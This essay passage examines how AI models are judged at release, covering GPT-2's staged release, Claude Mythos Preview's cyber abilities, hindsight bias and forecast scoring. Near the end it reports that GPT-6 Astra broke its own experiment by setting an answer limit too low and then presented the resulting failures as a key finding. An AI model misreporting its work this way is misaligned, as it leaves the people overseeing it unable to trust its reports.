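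The timing of the search further limits what we can learn from it. When OpenAI reported the finding, the 774M model had been public for 11 weeks and the 1.5B model had only just come out, so nobody could yet have seen what people would do with free access to the full model. People who thought GPT-2 harmless and people who thought withholding it had worked would both have expected no misuse by November.

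### Four questions about one warning

People who call the warning a false alarm or a correct prediction are usually answering several questions at once. One is whether GPT-2 had the abilities that worried OpenAI. It largely did. It could write short news stories that many readers believed, and fine-tuning could give it an extremist's style, but it could not do this reliably. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that it was still difficult to get convincing form messages from it consistently without a person checking them.

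Clark's 2024 essay is the most useful later account of whether harm followed. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was the mass production of low-grade web content for money, which OpenAI had not listed, although it is close to the spam that OpenAI did list. Clark's admission of his own error makes him more credible, but he gave no figures and relied on his general impression.

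Clark said that he and his colleagues had been wrong about the timing of the misuses, which they had seen as imminent. He blamed their habit of asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few groups had comparable skills. Misuse became common only once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back up its list of misuses. It had studied fake news, for example, but not impersonation. OpenAI had partly corrected the mistake about timing by November 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled people were not as immediate as they had thought. They expected simple interfaces to change that, but said it was hard to predict when.

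Withholding GPT-2 did not keep a model of this size from the public for long, since OpenGPT-2 came out after six months. Clark suspected that the decision had backfired, because people built their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong. This is plausible for OpenGPT-2, whose makers released it partly to show that they could. It fits GROVER less well, because its makers also held back their larger models at first. But Connor Leahy, the Munich student who had trained his own 1.5B model, planned to publish it and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He also explained in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's.

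Clark's broader argument was that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. He estimated that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost $250 in 2024. Andrej Karpathy's run a month later cost $672, which makes the fall about 75-fold, but this is still steep enough to support Clark's argument. That argument counts against a permanent ban, but OpenAI had wanted only a delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Researchers used the time to test for bias and did some of the preparation for misuse. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public became any more sceptical of what it read.

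*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some researchers still recommended staged release after the dispute over GPT-2. It also describes how the approach can fail. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own systems first. Within a day, the user surprisetalk (2026) had posted an old Slate article about GPT-2 on the forum Hacker News, under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. One reply listed GPT-2 first among OpenAI's overhyped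 moments.

Others disagreed about whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better excuse for caution. An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge called OpenAI's caution in 2019 "born out of ignorance" and contrasted it with Anthropic's. On Hacker News in June, the commenter minimaxir argued that caution was fairer in 2019, because nobody knew then what good text generation would do to society. By 2026, he said, people understood this better and the talk of danger was a marketing gimmick. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained, as critics had in 2019, that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

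Some outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up over earlier ones and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* brought together the public evidence. In one of the institute's simulations, Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done.

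Epoch AI distinguished finding a weakness from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that a version of GPT-5.5 seemed just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI explained that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

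The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the programme, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding weaknesses than the earlier tools.

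The comparison with GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview's abilities were hype. It would be a weak argument even if GPT-2 had been a complete false alarm, because we can learn little about one model's abilities from a mistake about another model's effects. The evidence also differs. Fake news does harm only if people read it, believe it and act on it, and in 2019 OpenAI could measure only part of that chain. With an exploit, a tester can check directly whether it gives an attacker control of a program.

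The comparison is more useful as a warning about predicting harm. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such abilities would probably force companies to fix software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Like OpenAI's forecast in 2019, this one depends on what attackers do. Early users told Axios that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their results. But a source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos found more than earlier models did, with less detailed instructions. If Clark was right that misuse spreads when a technology becomes easy to use, how much instruction a model needs matters at least as much as its benchmark score.

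Defenders could also use the two delays differently. OpenAI's partners could study how readers responded to fake text, but could not make them immune to it. A company with early access to Mythos Preview can fix a particular flaw, and the fix still works after rival models catch up. Companies may not have had long to make these fixes, because on Epoch AI's central estimates GPT-5.5 was only about four months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview.

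## Hindsight, selection and models that went the other way

Some people cite GPT-2 as a hyped model that turned out to be harmless, and others cite it as a dismissed model that turned out to be important. Both groups are using an example they remember because of what came after it. Knowing the outcome changes how they see the early evidence, and they rarely count the models that drew similar criticism and never became famous.

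### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments date from 1975. Fischhoff (2003) describes them in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal.

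Fischhoff assigned the students to five groups at random. One group read only the passage. Each of the others also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as true, so three groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage. The table gives the average estimates from groups of 20.

| Outcome | Students who knew no outcome | Students who had read that it happened |
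|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it had been more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an outcome happened multiplied the odds students gave it by about 1.96, and by more when the outcome had seemed unlikely.

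Part of this increase could be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff's second experiment makes that defence much weaker. He told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who didn't, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

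FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, the most relevant one here. The conclusion of one failed attempt, from 2025, was that the original result does not replicate well. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than Fischhoff's exact percentages.

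Anyone who now says that GPT-2's importance was obvious in 2019 is attempting the task from the second experiment. Suppose a well-informed reader in February 2019 would have given GPT-2 a 20% chance of leading to something as widely used as ChatGPT. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 1.96 gives 0.49, so the reader would now sincerely remember having given it a 33% chance.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got 4.28 from students who were given no outcome, 5.78 from those who had read that the British won and 4.11 from those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

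The rise in GPT-2's scores with model size stands out now, but readers in 2019 also saw shrinking gains on LAMBADA and summaries that scored hardly better than random sentences. If larger models had stopped improving at ten billion parameters, people would now call the shrinking gains an obvious warning. What people wrote in 2019 is a better guide to what they thought then than their memories are. Jeffrey Wu, one of GPT-2's makers, said that year that progress might level off, which he would hardly have said if the outcome had been obvious.

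Hindsight can also distort how we judge the misuse warning. We now know that the serious misuse came mostly with later models, so OpenAI's caution in February 2019 is likely to look less reasonable than it was.

### Counting the models nobody remembers

Selection is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies release 104 models, 100 of which have visible flaws.

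| | Became a milestone | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws at release | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| No visible flaws at release | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In this example, 5 in 100 models with visible flaws became milestones, compared with one in four of the models without them, so visible flaws in a new model are a bad sign. Someone who studies only the six milestones would not see this. They would find that five of the six, or 83%, looked flawed at first, and might conclude that critics usually miss the important models.

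Nobody knows the real numbers for language models. To find them, someone would need a full list of the models released in some period and a definition of "milestone" agreed on beforehand. Researchers have been able to do something similar for scientific papers because databases record neglected papers as well as famous ones.

### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that other scientists ignore for years and then cite heavily. van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, searched about 7.2 million medical publications for them. In their main count, a paper qualified if it got at most one citation a year on average in its first five years and at least five a year in the next five. Of the papers from 1980 to 2007 that had such a quiet start, 5,247 woke up and 4,281,407 did not:

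5,247 / (5,247 + 4,281,407) ≈ 0.12%

That is roughly one in 800, which van Raan and Winnink round to one in a thousand. Among the most recent papers they could compare, the number of sleeping beauties was roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the length of the sleep, so papers that slept for ten years were about an eighth as common as those that slept for five. An earlier study, described in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, used a different definition and found 1.3 such papers in every 10,000. The famous exceptions are therefore a misleading guide to the prospects of neglected papers, though these rates do not carry over to language models.

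Any such count depends on where the researchers set their thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a "beauty coefficient":

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed over t from 0 to the peak year

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication. The peak year is the one with the most citations, and ℓₜ is the height, in year t, of a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak. If a paper gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 8 citations, the line runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so B is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. B is 0 for a paper whose citations follow the line exactly, and for one that peaks in its first year.

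Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One physics paper from 1951 had few citations until 1994 and reached a B of 1,722, but many others had milder delays. Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is much less exceptional than earlier studies had suggested.

GPT-2 does not fit the pattern, because people noticed it at once and disagreed about how much it mattered. Its citation records are too poor to calculate a reliable B, but newspapers covered it on the first day, and more than five groups had replicated it within six months. Even for prompting, its most underrated feature, only 15 months passed before GPT-3, while the shortest sleep that van Raan and Winnink studied is five years.

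### Seven models from one company

A fixed list of models gives a fairer picture than examples chosen because their reputations changed. The table covers OpenAI's original GPT, here called GPT-1, and six of its best-known successors. Each entry simplifies a mixed reception to fit on one line.

| Model | At release | A year or more later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | Records on 9 of 12 language tests | Far behind newer models, remembered as the design that OpenAI enlarged into GPT-2 |
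| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Fluent, but rambling and not ready for practical use | A milestone |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Unreliable common sense, but surprising poems and code | The basis for the work that led to ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Eloquent, but often wrong | A product with 100 million weekly users, still often wrong |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Right on the old trick questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed | Well behind newer models, and weaker on METR's revised tests than on its first ones |
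| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Good at writing, but behind reasoning models in mathematics | Better than o1 at predicting text, but lower on an index of general ability |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Better test scores, but a disappointment to many users | Behind GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, with its place in history unsettled after 16 months |

GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT clearly gained standing. GPT-1 and GPT-4 are harder to classify, and opinion of GPT-4.5 has hardly changed. As tools, the older models have all lost standing because their successors do the same work better. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 gained standing as predecessors because of what OpenAI built from them.

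ChatGPT's reputation grew because people used it, although its main flaw remained. OpenAI warned in its announcement that the program made things up and that fixing this would be hard. A year later, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), 100 million people were using it every week. The early judgement about accuracy was correct but did not help predict the program's popularity.

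Seven models are too few to establish a rate, and they are not independent cases. For example, GPT-3's success is a large part of why people now admire GPT-2. The list also contains only models from a company that became a leader in its field, so it leaves out the kind of failure that the invented example was meant to count.

### Galactica and Megatron-Turing

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Meta had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and said it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write scientific code. Users soon found that it invented references. In Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, said its output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".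 Meta took down the public demonstration after three days. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compared Galactica's fate to that of Microsoft's "infamous racist chatbot".

A letter in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* called the research impressive and said the model did well at mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice questions. But its writer objected to the release and thought Meta should have assessed the possible harms more thoroughly first.

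Critics made much the same complaint about GPT-2 and ChatGPT as Black did about Galactica, so the flaw alone cannot explain why Galactica fared so much worse. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less than other models did, though she was defending her own company's work and the article gives no figures. She attributed the reaction to people expecting a product that would write their papers, when Meta had meant Galactica as a research project.

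This is plausible, but Meta had encouraged the expectation by advertising those uses. A false reference is also a more serious fault in a scientific paper than in a casual chat. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online through the criticism, so people had time to find out what it was good for. Galactica did have some later influence, because Meta drew on the experience when it released Llama, its next family of models. Researchers were still asking Pineau for Galactica a year later. Even so, its first critics were right about the demonstration, and Galactica never became a milestone.

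Megatron-Turing NLG 530B had a better start. Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2021, and its main distinction was its size. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, it scored 76.6% without worked examples, against GPT-3's 76.2%. A few months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 77.4% with only 70 billion parameters.

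Chinchilla's advantage was the amount of text. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Microsoft and Nvidia had used 270 billion. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the computation for each:

Megatron-Turing: 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion ≈ 8.6 × 10²³

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³

DeepMind therefore got a slightly better score with about two-thirds of the computation. Chinchilla also did better on many other tests, and Megatron-Turing came to look like a poor use of a training budget. Its makers had used most of their computation to make the model larger, as the 2020 scaling laws had recommended. Someone who had learned from GPT-2 and GPT-3 to pay most attention to the larger model would have picked the wrong one in 2021.

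### Whether early judgements err low

Even if GPT-2 is a special case, people might still tend to underestimate AI. The broadest recent evidence is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with about 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), who gave numerical predictions for specific dates. Todd also joined the panel. The table shows some of the results.

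| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

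Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

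Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread the scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so people who expect the next step to add two more points will forecast too little.

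However, this method is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already be shown to be too low, but not too high, because AI still had two months to catch up. For example, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue may still turn out to be too high. The sample is also small. Of the five formal forecasts Todd counts, three were within the stated range and two were much too low. If misses were equally likely in either direction, both would fall on the same side half the time. These two were also about mathematics and programming, where AI advanced unusually fast. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

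Other scorers have found the opposite error, with forecasts expecting faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. A July 2021 analysis, summarised by Open Philanthropy (2023), examined 64 settled questions about AI and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was.

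AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records one success among five settled predictions, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss by its deadline, so a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. Todd judges company leaders more leniently, and finds that most of what they expected within six months happened within six to 18.

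The one success on that list surprised the experts. In 2022 they had expected AI to win the gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The evidence that forecasts were too low is therefore strongest for mathematics and programming since about 2022. It does not cover every aspect of AI or every period.

These forecasts are also weak evidence about whether people misjudge a model when it comes out, because a reviewer can describe a model accurately without knowing how good the next one will be. The closest thing to evidence that people misjudge existing systems is a reader's comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*. The reader complained that experts surveyed in 2022 had put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and that AI had clearly reached at least one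 of the milestones before the survey came out. The second complaint would be an example of misjudging existing systems, but it rests on one reader's interpretation of the survey.

In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that his earlier judgement "was probably true at the time", but he took back his suspicion that language models might be the wrong tool for the job.

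## Judging a new model when it is released

De Neufville could take back his earlier verdict on language models because he had written down a claim that could be proved wrong. Few verdicts on GPT-2 were that specific. A reviewer who wants to judge the next model better can follow seven steps, each of which addresses a problem that arose with GPT-2.

1. Say which question the verdict answers. Many people who seemed to disagree about GPT-2 were answering different ones.
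2. Write down who could use what. Reporters with the full GPT-2 and people at home with the smallest version were judging different models.
3. Give the average, the best and the worst result. The unicorn story showed readers only the best of ten.
4. Test earlier and smaller versions in the same way. A low score may belong to a series that is rising with size, as GPT-2's did.
5. Try several prompts, sampling rules and other set-ups. A simple word filter was enough to change GPT-2's result on LAMBADA.
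6. Make forecasts with a date and a probability. Alexander's comparison of AI to a brain at 5% capacity had neither.
7. Mark the forecasts when the date comes. Hindsight bias makes memory a poor substitute.

### Which question, and with what access

Reviewers still disagreed about new models in November 2026, when two groups compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on different tasks and reached opposite verdicts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be right, and the more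 useful one for a buyer is the one whose tasks are closer to the buyer's own work.

A single overall score hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering tests alone.

Evaluators also still differ in their access to new models. Mollick (2026) had used Fable 5.2 "quite a bit" before its launch and, on the day of release, called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.2, through a programming interface and with some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers who know about these arrangements can ask who chose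 the tasks and who had a say in the wording, though the arrangements don't make either verdict wrong.

### Average, best and worst

Suppose that half of GPT-2's attempts are good, as OpenAI estimated for familiar topics, and that the attempts are independent. Then for four attempts

at least one good: 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%

all four good: (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%

With the same model, someone who picks the best of four texts will nearly always have something good to show, while someone who needs four usable texts in a row will nearly always be disappointed.

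The assumption that attempts are independent is often wrong. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeds on about a third of them, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last third, its average success rate is again 50%. But the chance of at least one success in four attempts is only 1/3 + 1/3 × 94% ≈ 65%, and the chance of four successes is 1/3 + 1/3 × 6% ≈ 35%. A tester therefore cannot work out the best and worst results from the average and has to measure them.

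In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google made these measurements on current models. They wrote short questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Each question has three close variants, for a total of 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Every model answered every question six times.

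The team estimated how often a model would be right four times in a row by counting the ways to choose four of its six answers. If five of the six are right, 5 of the 15 possible choices leave out the wrong answer. The model then scores 83% on average and 100% for getting at least one right in four, but only 33% for getting all four right.

| Model and task | Average | At least one of four right | All four right | All sixteen right, over four variants |
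|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, familiar topics, if attempts are independent | 50% | 94% | 6% | – |
| GPT-5, METR tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, estimated as above | 50% | 65% | 35% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Humanity's First Exam | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, same exam | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, same exam | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a small model, same exam | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

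The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers in a group right only 86% of the time.

Repeating a question reveals less than rewording it. If Fable 5.2's errors fell at random, it would answer correctly four times in a row 76% of the time (0.934⁴). It actually does so 91.5% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on certain questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across different wordings, the errors are close to independent. If they were fully independent, the model would get all sixteen attempts right, four at each of four wordings, 70% of the time (0.915⁴), and the measured figure is 73.7%. A tester with sixteen attempts would therefore learn more by dividing them among several wordings.

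These scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one model got wrong in trials. People with pen and paper answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the team had dropped every question that fewer than three in four people solved. A single answer from Fable 5.2 is thus about as reliable as one from a person. However, people did best on questions about pictures, while misread pictures caused 73% of the models' wrong answers.

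### Earlier versions and other set-ups

The measure a reviewer chooses can change how large an improvement looks. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the average score on Humanity's First Exam rose about 8 points, from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the score for getting all sixteen answers right rose 24 points, from 49.7% to 73.7%. A casual user would notice the change in the average, but a company that runs the model unattended would care more about the change in the all-sixteen score.

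Scores being compared should also come from the same edition of a test. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on Epoch AI's index, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. The index estimates all models and tests together, so new results can shift the scores of unchanged models.

The largest GPT-2 beat the smallest on every prediction test, but Kelly and colleagues found a less regular pattern in current models. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon got all sixteen answers right more often than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8% versus 80.5%), though the margins of error overlap.

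METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared an old model with a new one more directly. The researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, this difference can't be explained by better programmers choosing the better model. The study was a pilot on one task, so the figure may not carry over to other work.

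When METR measures time horizons, it first adjusts the software around a model on a small set of tasks, then runs the model on a larger, separate set, six times per task. The sets are separate because a task is no longer a fair test once a tester has adjusted the prompt until the model passes it. Adjustments can make a great difference. On Humanity's First Exam, raising the reasoning effort, which lets a model work longer before it answers, took Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35% to 68% on the all-sixteen measure. The same change barely affected Gemini 4 Neon's score, so a reviewer who tested both models at low effort would have underrated only Claude Sonnet 5.5.

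The best set-up may also be too slow or expensive for most users. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to get the leading score on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reported both score and time when it launched GPT-6 Astra. On a computer-use test, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

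### How to mark a forecast

The usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

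The square makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster really believes the chance is q but writes down p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on p, and the first is zero only if p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and writes 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Writing 100% to sound decisive raises that to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Nguyen and Fithian used several proper scoring rules to check their revised time horizons, which scored better than METR's.

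*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a checkable forecast of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. When the author made the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within months, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the author concluded that the forecast was too low.

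In November METR put the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. If that is also the figure at the end of the year, the forecast can be marked as three statements:

| Statement | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 hours | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Over 24 hours | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Over 40 hours | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average of 0.11 is good, and the result is close to the median that the author had abandoned. However, METR had switched to harder tasks by November, and the horizon might have been longer on the old ones. A forecaster should therefore also specify what will count if the test changes.

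### A record for GPT-2, dated February 2019

Everything in the next table was public within about two weeks of the announcement.

| Entry | GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Does it predict text well? | Yes, with records on seven of eight datasets |
| Is it useful without further training? | No, with 4.1% on Natural Questions and summaries barely better than random sentences |
| Who could use what? | A few reporters: the full model, through an interface. The public: the 117M model, 500 random samples and OpenAI's chosen ones |
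| Average | About half of samples reasonable on familiar topics, by OpenAI's own estimate |
| Best | The unicorn story, chosen from ten attempts |
| Worst | Not measured, though OpenAI listed failures such as fires burning under water |
| Smaller versions | 46.0%, 55.5% and 60.1% on LAMBADA, against 63.2% for the largest |
| Best earlier system | 59.2% on LAMBADA |
| Set-ups tried | Word filter and "TL;DR:" helped; OpenAI did not know how much fine-tuning would add |

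These entries support much the same verdict as Radford and colleagues gave in their paper. The main thing missing is the worst result, which nobody outside OpenAI could have measured on the full model.

Nobody can fill in the forecasts honestly now, because everyone knows what happened. The questions and forecasts below are invented, only to show how the marking works.

| Forecast made on 14 February 2019 | Probability | Outcome | Score |
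|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year, outsiders publish a copy of the full-size model | 80% | Yes, in August 2019 | 0.04 |
| By the end of 2019, OpenAI reports strong evidence of misuse | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Within two years, a larger model answers over 20% of Natural Questions without searching or training on them | 20% | Yes, GPT-3 with 29.9% | 0.64 |

The average is 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% to everything, although two of the three forecasts were good. The third was a reasonable guess at the time, since the score had risen only from 1% to 4% as model size increased thirteenfold. With so few forecasts, one surprise decides the average, so a reviewer needs dozens of them before it means much.

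### A record for Claude Fable 5.2, dated December 2026

The best evidence on Fable 5.2's practical work comes from Epoch AI. Hong gave six models tasks from the organisation's work and marked the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

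*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, explains that models may be meeting the easier criteria, so a score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the work is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Somebody has to know the work well to catch an error like that, and finding it may take much of the time the model saved.

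METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

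| Entry | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Can it do Epoch AI's work unsupervised? | No, not on any task tested |
| Is it better than Fable 5.1? | Yes, with 82% of Epoch AI's criteria against 65% in October |
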